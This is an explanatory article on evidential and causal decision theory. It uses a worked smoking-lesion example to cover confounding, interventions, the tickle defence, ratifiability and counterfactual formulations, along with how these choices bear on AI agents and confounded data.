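# Causal and associational grounds for valuing actions in AI agents

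## Two ways an action can look desirable

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be certain of the outcome. An agent here is anything that selects among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its utilities are numbers that measure how much it wants each possible outcome, and its credences are probabilities between 0 and 1 that measure how strongly it believes each claim. On the standard account, an agent chooses rationally if it takes the action that does best by its own utilities and credences.

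That account doesn't specify how an action must be connected to a good outcome for the outcome to count in the action's favour. Causes are usually signs of their effects, but something can be a sign of an outcome without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If one toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, although the first toss doesn't affect the second. Actions can be signs in the same way. So an agent might value an action because the action is associated with an outcome the agent wants, or only because the agent believes the action would help bring that outcome about.

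The example philosophers most often use to separate these two grounds comes from a real controversy. By the 1950s, it was widely known that lung cancer was much more common among smokers than among non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that this association did not prove that smoking caused the disease. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he suggested that a pre-cancerous condition might lead people to smoke, or that a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer. A year later, in the letter *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he added data on twins. Smoking habits differed distinctly in 24% of identical pairs and 51% of fraternal pairs, which is good evidence that genes affect smoking. The letter had no data on whether the same genes cause cancer.

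Fisher's genetic hypothesis about lung cancer was wrong. The disease had become far more common within a few decades, much too quickly for a gene to have spread, and *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) explains that this trend refuted the hypothesis. Twin research published in 1996 found that when only one of two identical twins smoked, lung cancer was more common in the smokers. Smoking is the primary risk factor for the disease, according to the WHO's *Lung cancer* (2026). Philosophers still use Fisher's hypothesis as a fictional example.

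### The smoking lesion

In the story, a gene (a lesion in some versions, hence the name) causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Susan, who knows all this, enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to smoke. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) traces the pattern to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined an inherited gene that both draws people towards academic life and makes them terribly ill in middle age. Nozick's character, who may or may not carry the gene, has to decide whether to go to graduate school.

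Some numbers make Susan's problem definite. Suppose that 20% of people carry the gene. Of the carriers, 80% smoke; of everyone else, 20% do. Half of the carriers get cancer and 5% of the others do, whether or not they smoke. Smoking is worth +10 to Susan and cancer is worth −100, and the two simply add up. Susan has no information about her own genes and regards herself as a typical member of the population, so her credences match its frequencies. Among 1,000 people the figures come out like this:

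| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 carriers | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 800 others | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| All 1,000 | 320 | 88 | 680 | 52 |

A conditional probability, P(o | a), is the probability of outcome o given the information that action a was taken. To calculate it, divide the probability that both a and o occur by the probability of a. Here that means looking only at the people who took the action and counting how many of them had the outcome:

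- P(cancer | smoke) = 88 / 320 = 0.275
- P(cancer | abstain) = 52 / 680 ≈ 0.076

In this example, smokers get cancer more than three times as often as non-smokers, even though smoking harms no one. The gene accounts for the difference, because half of the smokers carry it (160 of 320), compared with about 6% of the non-smokers (40 of 680).

The next step is to combine these probabilities with what Susan wants. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. With the conditional probabilities as weights:

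- smoking: 0.275 × (−100 + 10) + 0.725 × 10 = −17.5
- abstaining: 0.076 × (−100) + 0.924 × 0 ≈ −7.6

These are the associational values of the two actions, and abstaining has the higher one. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should take the action whose performance would be the best news. Before Susan decides, her credence that she will get cancer is 0.14, since 140 of the 1,000 people do. News that she will smoke would raise it to 0.275, and news that she will abstain would lower it to about 0.076. On this straightforward application of EDT, Susan should abstain, even though she would enjoy smoking and it would not harm her.

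### Setting the action from outside

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Susan's graph has one arrow from the gene to smoking and another from the gene to cancer, with none between smoking and cancer. The gene is a confounder, which is a common cause of an action and an outcome that makes them associated even if neither affects the other. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) presents the smoking lesion as a standard case of what statisticians call confounding.

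To distinguish what smoking causes from what it indicates, we have to ask what would happen if something other than the gene determined whether Susan smokes. An intervention, written do(a), sets an action from outside, so that its usual causes no longer influence it. On the graph, this means erasing every arrow that points into the action and keeping the rest. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a garden sprinkler. Someone who sees that the sprinkler is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on can't infer either from having done so.

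The arithmetic follows the graph. For any combination of gene, smoking and cancer, the ordinary probability is a product of three factors:

P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene)

The middle factor describes how the gene influences smoking. An intervention removes that influence, so the factor drops out. What remains, summed over carriers and non-carriers, is the interventional probability:

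P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14

The sum for do(abstain) is identical. If a government forced all 1,000 people to smoke, 140 of them would get cancer, and if it banned cigarettes the same 140 would. Expected utility with these probabilities as weights gives the causal values:

- smoking: 0.14 × (−100 + 10) + 0.86 × 10 = −4
- abstaining: 0.14 × (−100) + 0.86 × 0 = −14

The order has reversed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should take the action it expects to have the best effects, so Susan smokes. In Sjölander's terms, the associational value of smoking is the average utility of people who actually smoke, while the causal value is the average utility if everyone had to smoke.

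If Susan knew that she carried the gene, smoking would be worth −40 to her and abstaining −50. If she knew that she did not, smoking would be worth +5 and abstaining −5. The four values calculated earlier are all averages of these numbers, and only the weights differ. The causal calculation gives carriers a weight of 20% for both actions, while the associational calculation gives them 50% for smoking and about 6% for abstaining. Because smoking is worth 10 more whether or not she carries the gene, abstaining can come out ahead only if the weights change with the action. With any fixed weights, smoking stays 10 points ahead, which is why, as *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) points out for a similar case, CDT recommends smoking whatever the agent believes about his genes.

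Almost everyone who has considered the case thinks that Susan should smoke, and Neal knows of no dissent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, gives the natural reason: abstaining would suppress evidence that Susan has a bad gene and leave her somewhat worse off, without changing her chance of getting cancer. Defenders of EDT mostly accept the verdict but dispute the calculation. They argue that a realistic gene would work by giving Susan a craving, and that once she had noticed the craving, she would learn nothing more about her genes from her decision. The figures above rule this out by assumption, since they make her choice her only clue about her genes.

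The gap between the two probabilities can be far wider than it is for Susan. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that intervening on a variable differs from conditioning on it, and uses a common cause that completely determines both of its effects. In Susan's story, this would mean that every carrier smokes and gets cancer, and nobody else does either. Anyone seen smoking would then be certain to get cancer, but making someone smoke would leave their probability of cancer at the share of carriers in the population, which might be one in a thousand.

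### When the two values coincide

Most decisions are not like this, so people can go through life without noticing that there are two quantities to choose between. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. Studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. If studying causes the whole difference between 90% and 20%, the decision to study is good news about the exam because studying helps, and these numbers are both the associational and the causal values of the two actions.

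An action and an outcome can be associated through paths that follow the arrows forward, from the action to its effects, or through paths that begin with an arrow pointing into the action, such as the one from smoking back to the gene and on to cancer. Statisticians call the second kind back-door paths. In general, P(o | a) equals P(o | do(a)) when all the back-door paths are blocked, so that no common cause is left to associate the action with the outcome. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) states the rule with background information included: if a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y, then P(Y | do(X), Z) = P(Y | X, Z). The equality would also fail if Fisher's other suggestion were true and early cancer made people smoke, because there would then be an arrow from the disease to smoking.

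A genetic test would be enough to make both rules favor smoking for Susan, whatever the result. The probability of cancer is 0.5 among carriers and 0.05 among non-carriers, whether or not they smoke, so once she knows her result, her choice gives no further evidence about cancer.

Random assignment can do the same without any knowledge of genes. Suppose researchers flip a coin for each of the 1,000 people to decide whether that person smokes. Carriers are then about equally common in both groups, and the cancer rate is about 14% in each. This is how a randomised trial works, and *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* describes such a trial as the accepted way to determine an interventional probability. The essay *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* gives a more everyday example. People who take some supplement may be healthier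 only because they also tend to exercise. In a trial that pays one group to take the supplement and gives the other a placebo, taking it is no longer a sign of a health-conscious person, and the association should disappear.

EDT and CDT often recommend the same action even when a confounder is present. The difference in cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers lowers smoking's associational value by (0.275 − 0.076) × 100, or just under 20 points, relative to abstaining. If Susan enjoyed smoking enough to value it at +25, smoking would have an associational value of −2.5 against −7.6 for abstaining, and EDT and CDT would both recommend it. They conflict only if she values smoking at more than 0 but less than about 20. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* observes that wherever the conditional and causal probabilities differ, a suitable choice of utilities will make the two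 rules disagree.

### Where the question arises for an AI agent

A programmer who tells an agent to "choose the action with the highest expected utility" has to settle, knowingly or not, which probabilities to use in the average. Glymour and Meek's *Conditioning and Intervening* argues that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is about whether to condition on an event, as EDT does, or on an intervention that brings the event about, as CDT does. CDT would win by default if every real choice were an intervention, but *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* objects that an intervention, in the technical sense, is a cause of the action that is independent of the action's other causes, and that a genuine choice may include no such cause. A robot still has to decide what to do even if earlier causes fully determine its decision. Its choice can then be a sign of whatever else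 those causes produced, much as Susan's smoking is a sign of her gene.

The question also arises in the data the agent learned from. *Deconfounding Reinforcement Learning in Observational Settings* (2018) uses the example of two treatments for kidney stones. Patient records show how often the people who received each treatment recovered, but a system that recommends treatments needs an estimate of how often patients would recover if all of them received that treatment. The paper describes confounding as the difference between these two probabilities. If doctors tend to give one treatment to the sicker patients, it will look worse in the records than it is.

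Such data can mislead even an agent with a sound decision rule. A program built to follow CDT, given the records of Susan's 1,000 people without the column for the gene, will find cancer rates of 0.275 among smokers and 0.076 among abstainers. If it treats these rates as the effects of smoking and abstaining, it will wrongly advise Susan to abstain. A million records of the same kind would make its estimates more precise but would not correct its advice.

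The data can also mislead an agent that follows EDT, for a different reason. The people in the records chose for themselves, under the influence of their genes. If Susan hands her decision to a program that has no information about her body, the program's choice is not evidence about her genes, and her probability of cancer is 0.14 whether or not the program chooses smoking. EDT, correctly applied, would then recommend smoking. A program that used the 0.275 and 0.076 from the records would miss this, because those figures describe choices influenced by genes, and its own choice is not.

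## Valuing an action by what it is evidence for

Evidential decision theory took its modern form in *The Logic of Decision*, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965 and revised in 1983. Jeffrey's theory assigns numbers to propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, such as "it will be sunny tomorrow" or "Susan smokes". A proposition's number is its desirability, which measures how much the agent wants it to be true. An action is a proposition that the agent can make true if she chooses, so its desirability is on the same scale as that of any other proposition.

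Most propositions can come true in more than one way. Susan might smoke and get cancer, or smoke and stay healthy. To find the desirability of a proposition A, take a set of possibilities S₁, …, Sₙ of which exactly one must hold (a partition) and average over them:

des(A) = P(S₁ | A) × des(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ | A) × des(A and Sₙ)

The weights are conditional probabilities, so they describe what the agent would expect if she learned that A was true. In a later text, *Decision*, Jeffrey writes this more briefly as des A = E(u | A), the expected utility given A. This formula gave Susan's associational values of −17.5 for smoking and about −7.6 for abstaining.

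*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) reports that Leonard Savage, another founder of modern decision theory, suggested to Jeffrey that a proposition's desirability measures its news value, meaning how much the agent would welcome learning that it is true. News is good or bad relative to what the agent already expects. Jeffrey therefore assigned zero desirability to propositions that are bound to be true, such as "Susan will smoke or she won't", because learning one of them is no news.

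Before she decides, Susan's expected utility is −10.8, since she gives herself a 32% chance of smoking and a 14% chance of cancer. If we set that value as zero, smoking scores −6.7 and abstaining about +3.2. The gap between them is unchanged, but the signs now show that smoking would be bad news for her and abstaining good news.

### What the theory gains by leaving causes out

The formula applies to outcomes as well as actions. On the original scale, cancer has a desirability of about −94 for Susan, slightly above −100 because 88 of the 140 people who get cancer also enjoy smoking. She can rank a sunny day above a rainy one in the same way, although she has no influence over the weather. Choosing then means making true the most desirable proposition within one's power. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, presents this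 as an advantage of the theory. Given Jeffrey's account of desirability, a defender of CDT has to say that rational agents sometimes reject the more desirable option.

The result also doesn't depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Susan's −17.5 came from dividing them into cancer and no cancer. Dividing them by gene instead gives the same figure: 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 5 = −17.5.

Rules that weight the possibilities by their unconditional probabilities, regardless of the action, lack this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass and wasted effort if she is going to fail. Her mistake is to divide the possibilities by whether she passes, which studying affects. The philosopher David Lewis defended CDT with a formula of this kind and had to restrict which partitions it could use. Other causal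 theorists have since found formulas that work for any partition, so EDT's advantage here is mainly its simplicity.

Jeffrey left causes out of his theory of choice to keep it simple. The theory relies on conditional probability, which probability theory defines exactly, so it avoids the dispute over causation. Philosophers still disagree about what causation is, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether.

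The theory may not avoid causes entirely, however. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out that someone applying it must first identify which propositions the agent can make true, and that this takes causal judgement. Susan can make it true that she smokes but not that she lacks the gene. The formula treats both propositions alike, so we need a view about what she controls to identify which one is an option.

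### Managing the news

Lewis objected in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In Susan's case, this means giving up a pleasure worth 10 points to get encouraging evidence about genes she can't change. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow takes the complaint to be that EDT favors acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would.

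The rule also can't distinguish Susan's imaginary world from one in which smoking is dangerous. If smoking itself raised the risk of cancer from 7.6% to 27.5%, abstaining would protect her, but the formula would give the same two values because it uses only the conditional probabilities.

A defender of EDT can answer that these are the right probabilities to use. To estimate how well off she will be if she smokes, Susan should consider only the cases in which she smokes, and in those cases she is quite likely to have the gene. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) reject EDT, but in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they concede that this reasoning has some appeal. In their formulation, EDT favors the act with the best distribution of outcomes, while CDT favors the act with the best distribution when everything outside the agent's control is held fixed.

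In Susan's case, most defenders of EDT instead try to show that their theory, properly applied, implies that she should smoke.

### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known attempt, the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. It is named after the noticeable sensation, or "tickle", that it assumes. In Susan's case, this is a craving caused by the gene.

We can add the craving to Susan's story without changing any of the earlier totals. Suppose that all 200 carriers have a craving for cigarettes and that 200 of the 800 non-carriers have one too. In both groups, 80% of the people with the craving smoke, and nobody without it does. That gives 160 smokers among the carriers and 160 among the others, as before. Now look only at the 400 people with the craving:

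- P(gene | craving) = 200 / 400 = 0.5
- P(gene | craving, smoke) = 160 / 320 = 0.5
- P(gene | craving, abstain) = 40 / 80 = 0.5

Once Susan has noticed her craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. In statistical terms, the craving screens off the choice from the gene. Her probability of cancer is 0.275 whether or not she smokes, so smoking is worth −17.5 and abstaining −27.5, and EDT recommends smoking. Abstaining looked better earlier because most abstainers never had the craving, but Susan has it whether or not she smokes.

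Real genes might work through something less obvious than a craving. Eells therefore argued more generally that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by influencing her beliefs and desires. If she already knows them, her choice gives her no further evidence about the common cause. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a metatickle. According to the argument, EDT and CDT agree for an agent who has it.

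Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise people who fall short of that. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes his two examples: someone whose choices depend on something besides her beliefs and desires, and someone who can't quite tell how strong those are until she acts. If Susan has the craving but can't detect it, her choice is her only clue to it, and EDT again recommends that she abstain.

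Even if Susan can feel the craving, her choice may still be evidence about whether she has the gene, if the gene also affects whether she acts on the craving. Suppose the gene weakens people's resolve, so that 90% of carriers with the craving smoke, compared with 60% of non-carriers with the craving. Among the 400 people with the craving, 180 of the 300 smokers would then be carriers, but only 20 of the 100 abstainers. The probability of cancer would be 0.32 for the smokers and 0.14 for the abstainers. Since Susan knows she has the craving, smoking would be worth −22 to her and abstaining −14, so EDT would again recommend abstaining.

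Eells could reply that weak resolve is a failure of rationality. Paul Horwich raised a related difficulty that doesn't depend on such a failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that an agent might know all her beliefs and desires and still be unsure how they produce her choices. For example, she might doubt that she maximises expected utility. Her choice could then give her evidence that she didn't get from knowing her beliefs and desires.

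#### Can deliberation remove the correlation?

Eells answered objections like Horwich's with a version of the defence in which the agent learns about herself while deliberating. She works out which option looks better, notices herself leaning towards it, treats the leaning as evidence and calculates again. By the time she is ready to act, she should already have all the evidence her choice could give her.

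In 1982, Brian Skyrms argued that this process can get stuck. Huttegger sets out the argument for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice, but it also applies to Susan. Suppose she becomes steadily more confident that she will take whichever option currently looks better, and that the gap between P(cancer | smoke) and P(cancer | abstain) shrinks towards zero as she approaches certainty about either choice.

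While she is undecided, the gap is about 0.2. That counts 20 points against smoking, which outweighs the 10 points of pleasure, so she starts leaning towards abstaining. As she grows more confident that she will abstain, the gap narrows. When it reaches 0.1, the two options are worth the same, so she leans no further and remains fairly sure, but not certain, that she will abstain. The outcome depends on where she started, because if she had begun almost certain that she would smoke, the gap would already have been below 0.1 and she would have gone on to smoke.

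Huttegger thinks Susan, in effect, stops deliberating too early. When two options tie, she may still have more to learn, because her choice is still correlated with the gene. In his models, the agent continues to examine her inclinations until the correlation disappears. She may first lean towards the evidential choice, but she then settles on the causal one.

Huttegger says this works for an agent who "acts with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. It can fail for an agent who thinks hidden factors influence her, or that a predictor understands her decision-making better than she does. Huttegger considers that position awkward for any agent, including one who follows CDT, but he doesn't consider it irrational.

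#### A case where removing the correlation isn't enough

The tickle defence has a further limitation that is easy to miss in Susan's case, because smoking is better for her with or without the gene. Once the correlation is gone, EDT must therefore favor smoking. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) gives an example in which no option is better in every case.

A man in a cinema would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to consciously notice, when and only when there is popcorn for sale. He considers himself very suggestible and is nearly sure that he will go to the lobby only if the signal influences him. His going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Going for popcorn is very good if there is some and very bad if there isn't. Sobel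 says the sensible choice is to stay in his seat, since he is nearly sure there is none.

EDT recommends that he go. If he deliberates in the way Eells described, he notices that he is inclined to go, becomes confident that he will, and so becomes confident that there is popcorn. By the end, going gives him no additional evidence about the popcorn, as the defence requires. But his deliberation has convinced him that there is popcorn, so he still goes, and EDT's recommendation is still bad.

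### Ratifiability

Jeffrey instead tried changing the rule. His solution relies on the difference between deciding to do something and doing it. Before choosing, the agent supposes that she has made a particular decision and asks whether carrying it out would still look best. If so, the action is ratifiable. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey summed up the idea as choosing "for the person you expect to be when you have chosen".

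Sobel gives a precise version. Write D(a) for the decision to do a, and des(b | D(a)) for the desirability that b would have once the agent knew she had decided on a. Then a is ratifiable if, for every alternative b:

des(a | D(a)) ≥ des(b | D(a))

In Susan's case, suppose that the gene influences her decision and has no further influence on whether she carries it out. If she knew that she had decided to abstain, her probability of having the gene would be about 6%. If some accident unrelated to her genes then led her to smoke after all, it would stay at 6%. Similarly, if she knew that she had decided to smoke, it would be 50% whatever happened next. The values are:

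| Supposed decision | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −17.5 | −27.5 |
| Abstain | +2.4 | −7.6 |

Ordinary EDT compares smoking after a decision to smoke (−17.5) with abstaining after a decision to abstain (−7.6). Jeffrey's test compares the two values within each row, where the decision is the same. Smoking is 10 points higher in both rows, so it is ratifiable and abstaining isn't.

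This reasoning assumes that accidents between decision and action have nothing to do with the gene. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave Jeffrey a counterexample in which a similar assumption fails. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess would probably stop the other too. Even after deciding to confess, each prisoner would then regard his own silence as a sign of the other's silence, so silence would look better. Confessing therefore fails the test, although Jeffrey was sure it was the right choice.

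Sobel doubts that many cases are like this. A stroke might prevent one prisoner from confessing, but it would be strange to expect the other to have a stroke too. A link between slips and genes is easier to imagine in the smoking case. Suppose that half of the carriers who decide to abstain absent-mindedly light a cigarette anyway, compared with 5% of non-carriers. Of the 680 people who decide to abstain, 20 carriers and 32 non-carriers would then smoke. Smoking after deciding to abstain would be a sign of the gene, and the cancer rate would be about 22% among those who slipped, against 6% among those who abstained. The values in the bottom row of the table would become −12.3 for smoking and −6.4 for abstaining, so abstaining would pass the test. The slips cannot involve a change of mind, because Jeffrey assumes in his test that the decision is final.

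The popcorn case is a problem for ratifiability even without any unusual accidents. If the man knew he had decided to go, he would be nearly sure there was popcorn, and going would look best. If he knew he had decided to stay and then found himself walking to the lobby, he would conclude that the signal had influenced him, which would again suggest there was popcorn. So going would look better than staying even after he had decided to stay. Going is therefore the only ratifiable choice, but Sobel thinks it is plainly the wrong one.

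In some situations, no act is ratifiable. Skyrms describes a "mean demon" who has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged for that act to go badly. If the demon predicted her choice, she loses 50 by choosing the first act or 100 by choosing the second; otherwise she loses nothing. Whichever act she decides on, she should expect the demon to have predicted it, so the other act then looks better. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would forbid both.

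Skyrms also doubts that the test serves Jeffrey's original purpose. Under Skyrms's own definition, an act passes if, supposing it has been performed rather than decided on, no alternative would then have had a higher expected utility. To apply this definition, we have to divide the possibilities into states that the act doesn't influence, which takes causal knowledge. Once we have that division, it is simpler to calculate the causal value of each act directly. Skyrms thinks the test's real importance is that it connects decision theory with game theory, where an equilibrium is a set of choices that no player would want to change alone.

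### What Jeffrey came to think

Jeffrey defended ratifiability in 1981. By the time he finished the second edition in 1983, he had changed his mind and wrote that it gives the right answer in many of the troublesome cases but, "alas", not all. Sobel believes he added the "alas" at the last minute, after hearing van Fraassen's example.

In *Decision*, Jeffrey notes that the criterion failed in certain cases, and he now takes the more radical view that problems like Susan's aren't really decision problems. In an ordinary decision, the agent's probability that she will perform an act changes as she makes up her mind, while her probability of the outcome given the act stays fixed. A smoker who thinks cigarettes cause cancer doesn't revise her estimate of the danger just because she is leaning towards quitting. Jeffrey proposes that treating one thing as a cause of another consists partly in expecting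 this kind of stability.

If the smoker believes Fisher's genetic hypothesis, only the probabilities given the gene stay fixed. In Jeffrey's example, people with a bad version of the gene have a 90% chance of continuing to smoke and a 20% chance of cancer, while people with the good version have a 50% chance of continuing and a 1% chance of cancer. A smoker who gives herself a 30% chance of having the bad version will put her probability of cancer at 9.3% if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. If she then learns which version she has, both figures become 20% for the bad version or 1% for the good one.

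Jeffrey concludes that this smoker is "not so much trying to make your mind up" as finding out how her genes have already made it up. Quitting would be better news, but in his view she can't simply choose to quit or to continue. He still thinks she would be foolish to try to quit, because continuing is preferable whichever version of the gene she has. That reasoning compares the two acts with the gene held fixed, as a causal decision theorist would.

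So Jeffrey keeps his formula by restricting the problems it applies to. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce, a defender of CDT, holds that an agent in such a case can still regard her decision as the cause of her act, however strongly the act is correlated with things she can't affect. If Joyce is right, Susan faces a real choice, and a theory of choice should be able to recommend an option.

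### Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, decision and causality*, rejects the common view that an agent needs causal knowledge to choose well. He argues that an option should be valued for what it indicates, whether or not it causes those things. He examines supposedly realistic examples in which evidential decision theory (EDT) is said to give bad advice, including medical ones like the smoking lesion, and argues that most of them fail. In the medical cases he relies largely on the tickle defence, which holds that a person who knows her own desires won't learn about her health from acting on them. Where a correlation remains even after accounting for everything the agent knows about herself, as it may in Newcomb's problem, Ahmed accepts EDT's recommendation.

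This position doesn't need the tickle defence to succeed everywhere. If Susan can't detect what is influencing her, Ahmed can say that her choice is evidence about her future and that she should take it into account. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one shares the intuition that Susan should smoke even then. Ahmed also argues against CDT directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some of these arguments rely on a disputed principle about sequences of choices, and that an agent controls only her current choice, not the whole sequence.

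Lewis also charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's 2021 response that a theory deserves this description if it recommends directly manipulating one's own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that makes one think everything is wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend this, because Susan evaluates the pill with her current beliefs, and given those beliefs, taking it is no evidence that she is healthy.

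Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but offer a case in which they think EDT does manage the news. Kidnappers flip a coin to decide whether to release John (heads) or torture him (tails). In each of two rounds, they show him a light, green for heads and red for tails, that matches the coin 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The kidnappers erase his memory after each round, and he is certain he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

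If John is someone who doesn't pay, the light is reliable and his probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, either the first light was red, in which case the probability is still 90%, or he saw green in the first round and is now in the second, in which case the two lights cancel out and the probability is 50%. Since he doesn't know which round he is in, his probability is between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT tells him to pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But the coin has already landed, and his dollar only makes the light less reliable.

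John has no gene or craving to notice, so the simple tickle defence doesn't help him. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that a ratifiability test would plausibly change the verdict, but they reject such tests because these sometimes forbid every available act. Their own argument assumes that seeing red *now* can give John evidence about the coin beyond the fact that he sees red at least once. Some philosophers deny this, and on their view paying wouldn't improve John's outlook.

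## Valuing an action by what it causes

Causal decision theory keeps Jeffrey's weighted average but changes the weights. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing each conditional probability with the probability of a conditional, a sentence of the form "if I did this, that would happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the suggestion and made it public in 1978.

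Logicians write "if I did a, o would happen" as a □→ o. With V(o) for how much the agent wants outcome o, the formula is:

U(a) = P(a □→ o₁) × V(o₁) + … + P(a □→ oₙ) × V(oₙ)

The probability that Susan would get cancer if she smoked is the share of the 1,000 people who would get cancer if they smoked, assuming that the answer is already settled for each person. This group consists of the 88 smokers who get cancer and the 52 non-smokers who get it, because smoking has no influence on the disease. They total 140, so P(smoke □→ cancer) is 0.14. The same 140 people would get cancer if they abstained, so the formula gives the causal values found earlier, −4 for smoking and −14 for abstaining.

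When Susan evaluates the conditional, she must not reason backwards from the act to its causes. She might think that if she abstained, she would have to be the sort of person who abstains, and so would probably lack the gene. That would lower her probability of cancer to 0.076, and the formula would then give the same advice as EDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of this mistake is someone at the edge of a cliff who supposes that if she jumped, she would have a parachute.

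Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the theory needs conditionals that hold fixed everything except the choice and whatever it influences. Interpreting "would" in these conditionals therefore requires causal judgement. Dorst argues in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that followers of Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop using such conditionals to explain CDT.

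The formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what would happen. Gallow describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Before anyone tosses the coin, it may be true neither that you would lose $99 by betting nor that you would lose $100. If you are sure of this, you give both conditionals a probability of zero. The bet then scores 0, the same as refusing it, so the theory permits you to take it.

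### Averaging over causal hypotheses

Lewis's 1981 version of CDT can handle the coin. It uses dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies in full how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend on what she does now. Such a hypothesis can mention chances, so it doesn't have to settle which way a coin would fall. Susan has two to consider: that her chance of cancer is 50% whether or not she smokes, and that it is 5% whether or not she smokes. Lewis's formula is:

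U(a) = P(K₁) × V(a and K₁) + … + P(Kₙ) × V(a and Kₙ)

Jeffrey's formula, applied to the same hypotheses, would differ only in weighting them by P(K | a) instead of P(K). With P(K), the 50% hypothesis has a weight of 0.2 for both acts, so smoking loses no value for being a sign of the gene.

With fixed weights, the choice of partition matters. Lewis observed that if we divide the possibilities by how good they are, the formula gives every act the same value. Dividing them by dependency hypotheses avoids this, because these hypotheses leave open what the agent does and describe what would follow from each option.

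Skyrms wanted to avoid relying on unexplained conditionals. In his version, each K is a full description of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence, such as whether Susan has the gene. The agent calculates an act's expected utility given each description, then averages the results using her unconditional credences in the descriptions. In Susan's case, this gives the same answer as Lewis's formula. Gallow proves that the two formulas give the same answer more generally, provided that each set of hypotheses fixes the chances, one set is a finer division of the other, and the agent's credences follow the chances.

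James Joyce worried that some questions about chance have no answer. For example, he thinks the facts don't determine how likely a child you never actually have would be to become a dentist. His version of CDT, like Sobel's, uses an operation called imaging. To condition on smoking, Susan discards the 680 non-smokers and looks at the remaining 320 people. To image on smoking, she keeps all 1,000 and imagines each non-smoker as a smoker, changing as little else as possible. Everyone keeps their genes, so 200 of the 1,000 imagined smokers are carriers and 140 get cancer.

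Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluate acts using different kinds of supposition. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened if Germany had had them, we may conclude that Hitler would have used them. This is the kind of supposition CDT uses. EDT uses the kind in which we suppose that Germany in fact had them. We still know that Hitler didn't use them, so we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped him.

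### Interventions and a worked example

The interventionist version of CDT uses the probabilities P(o | do(a)) as weights. Meek and Glymour proposed it in 1994, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock developed it further. Hitchcock writes in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* that graphical models make the effects of interventions simple to represent.

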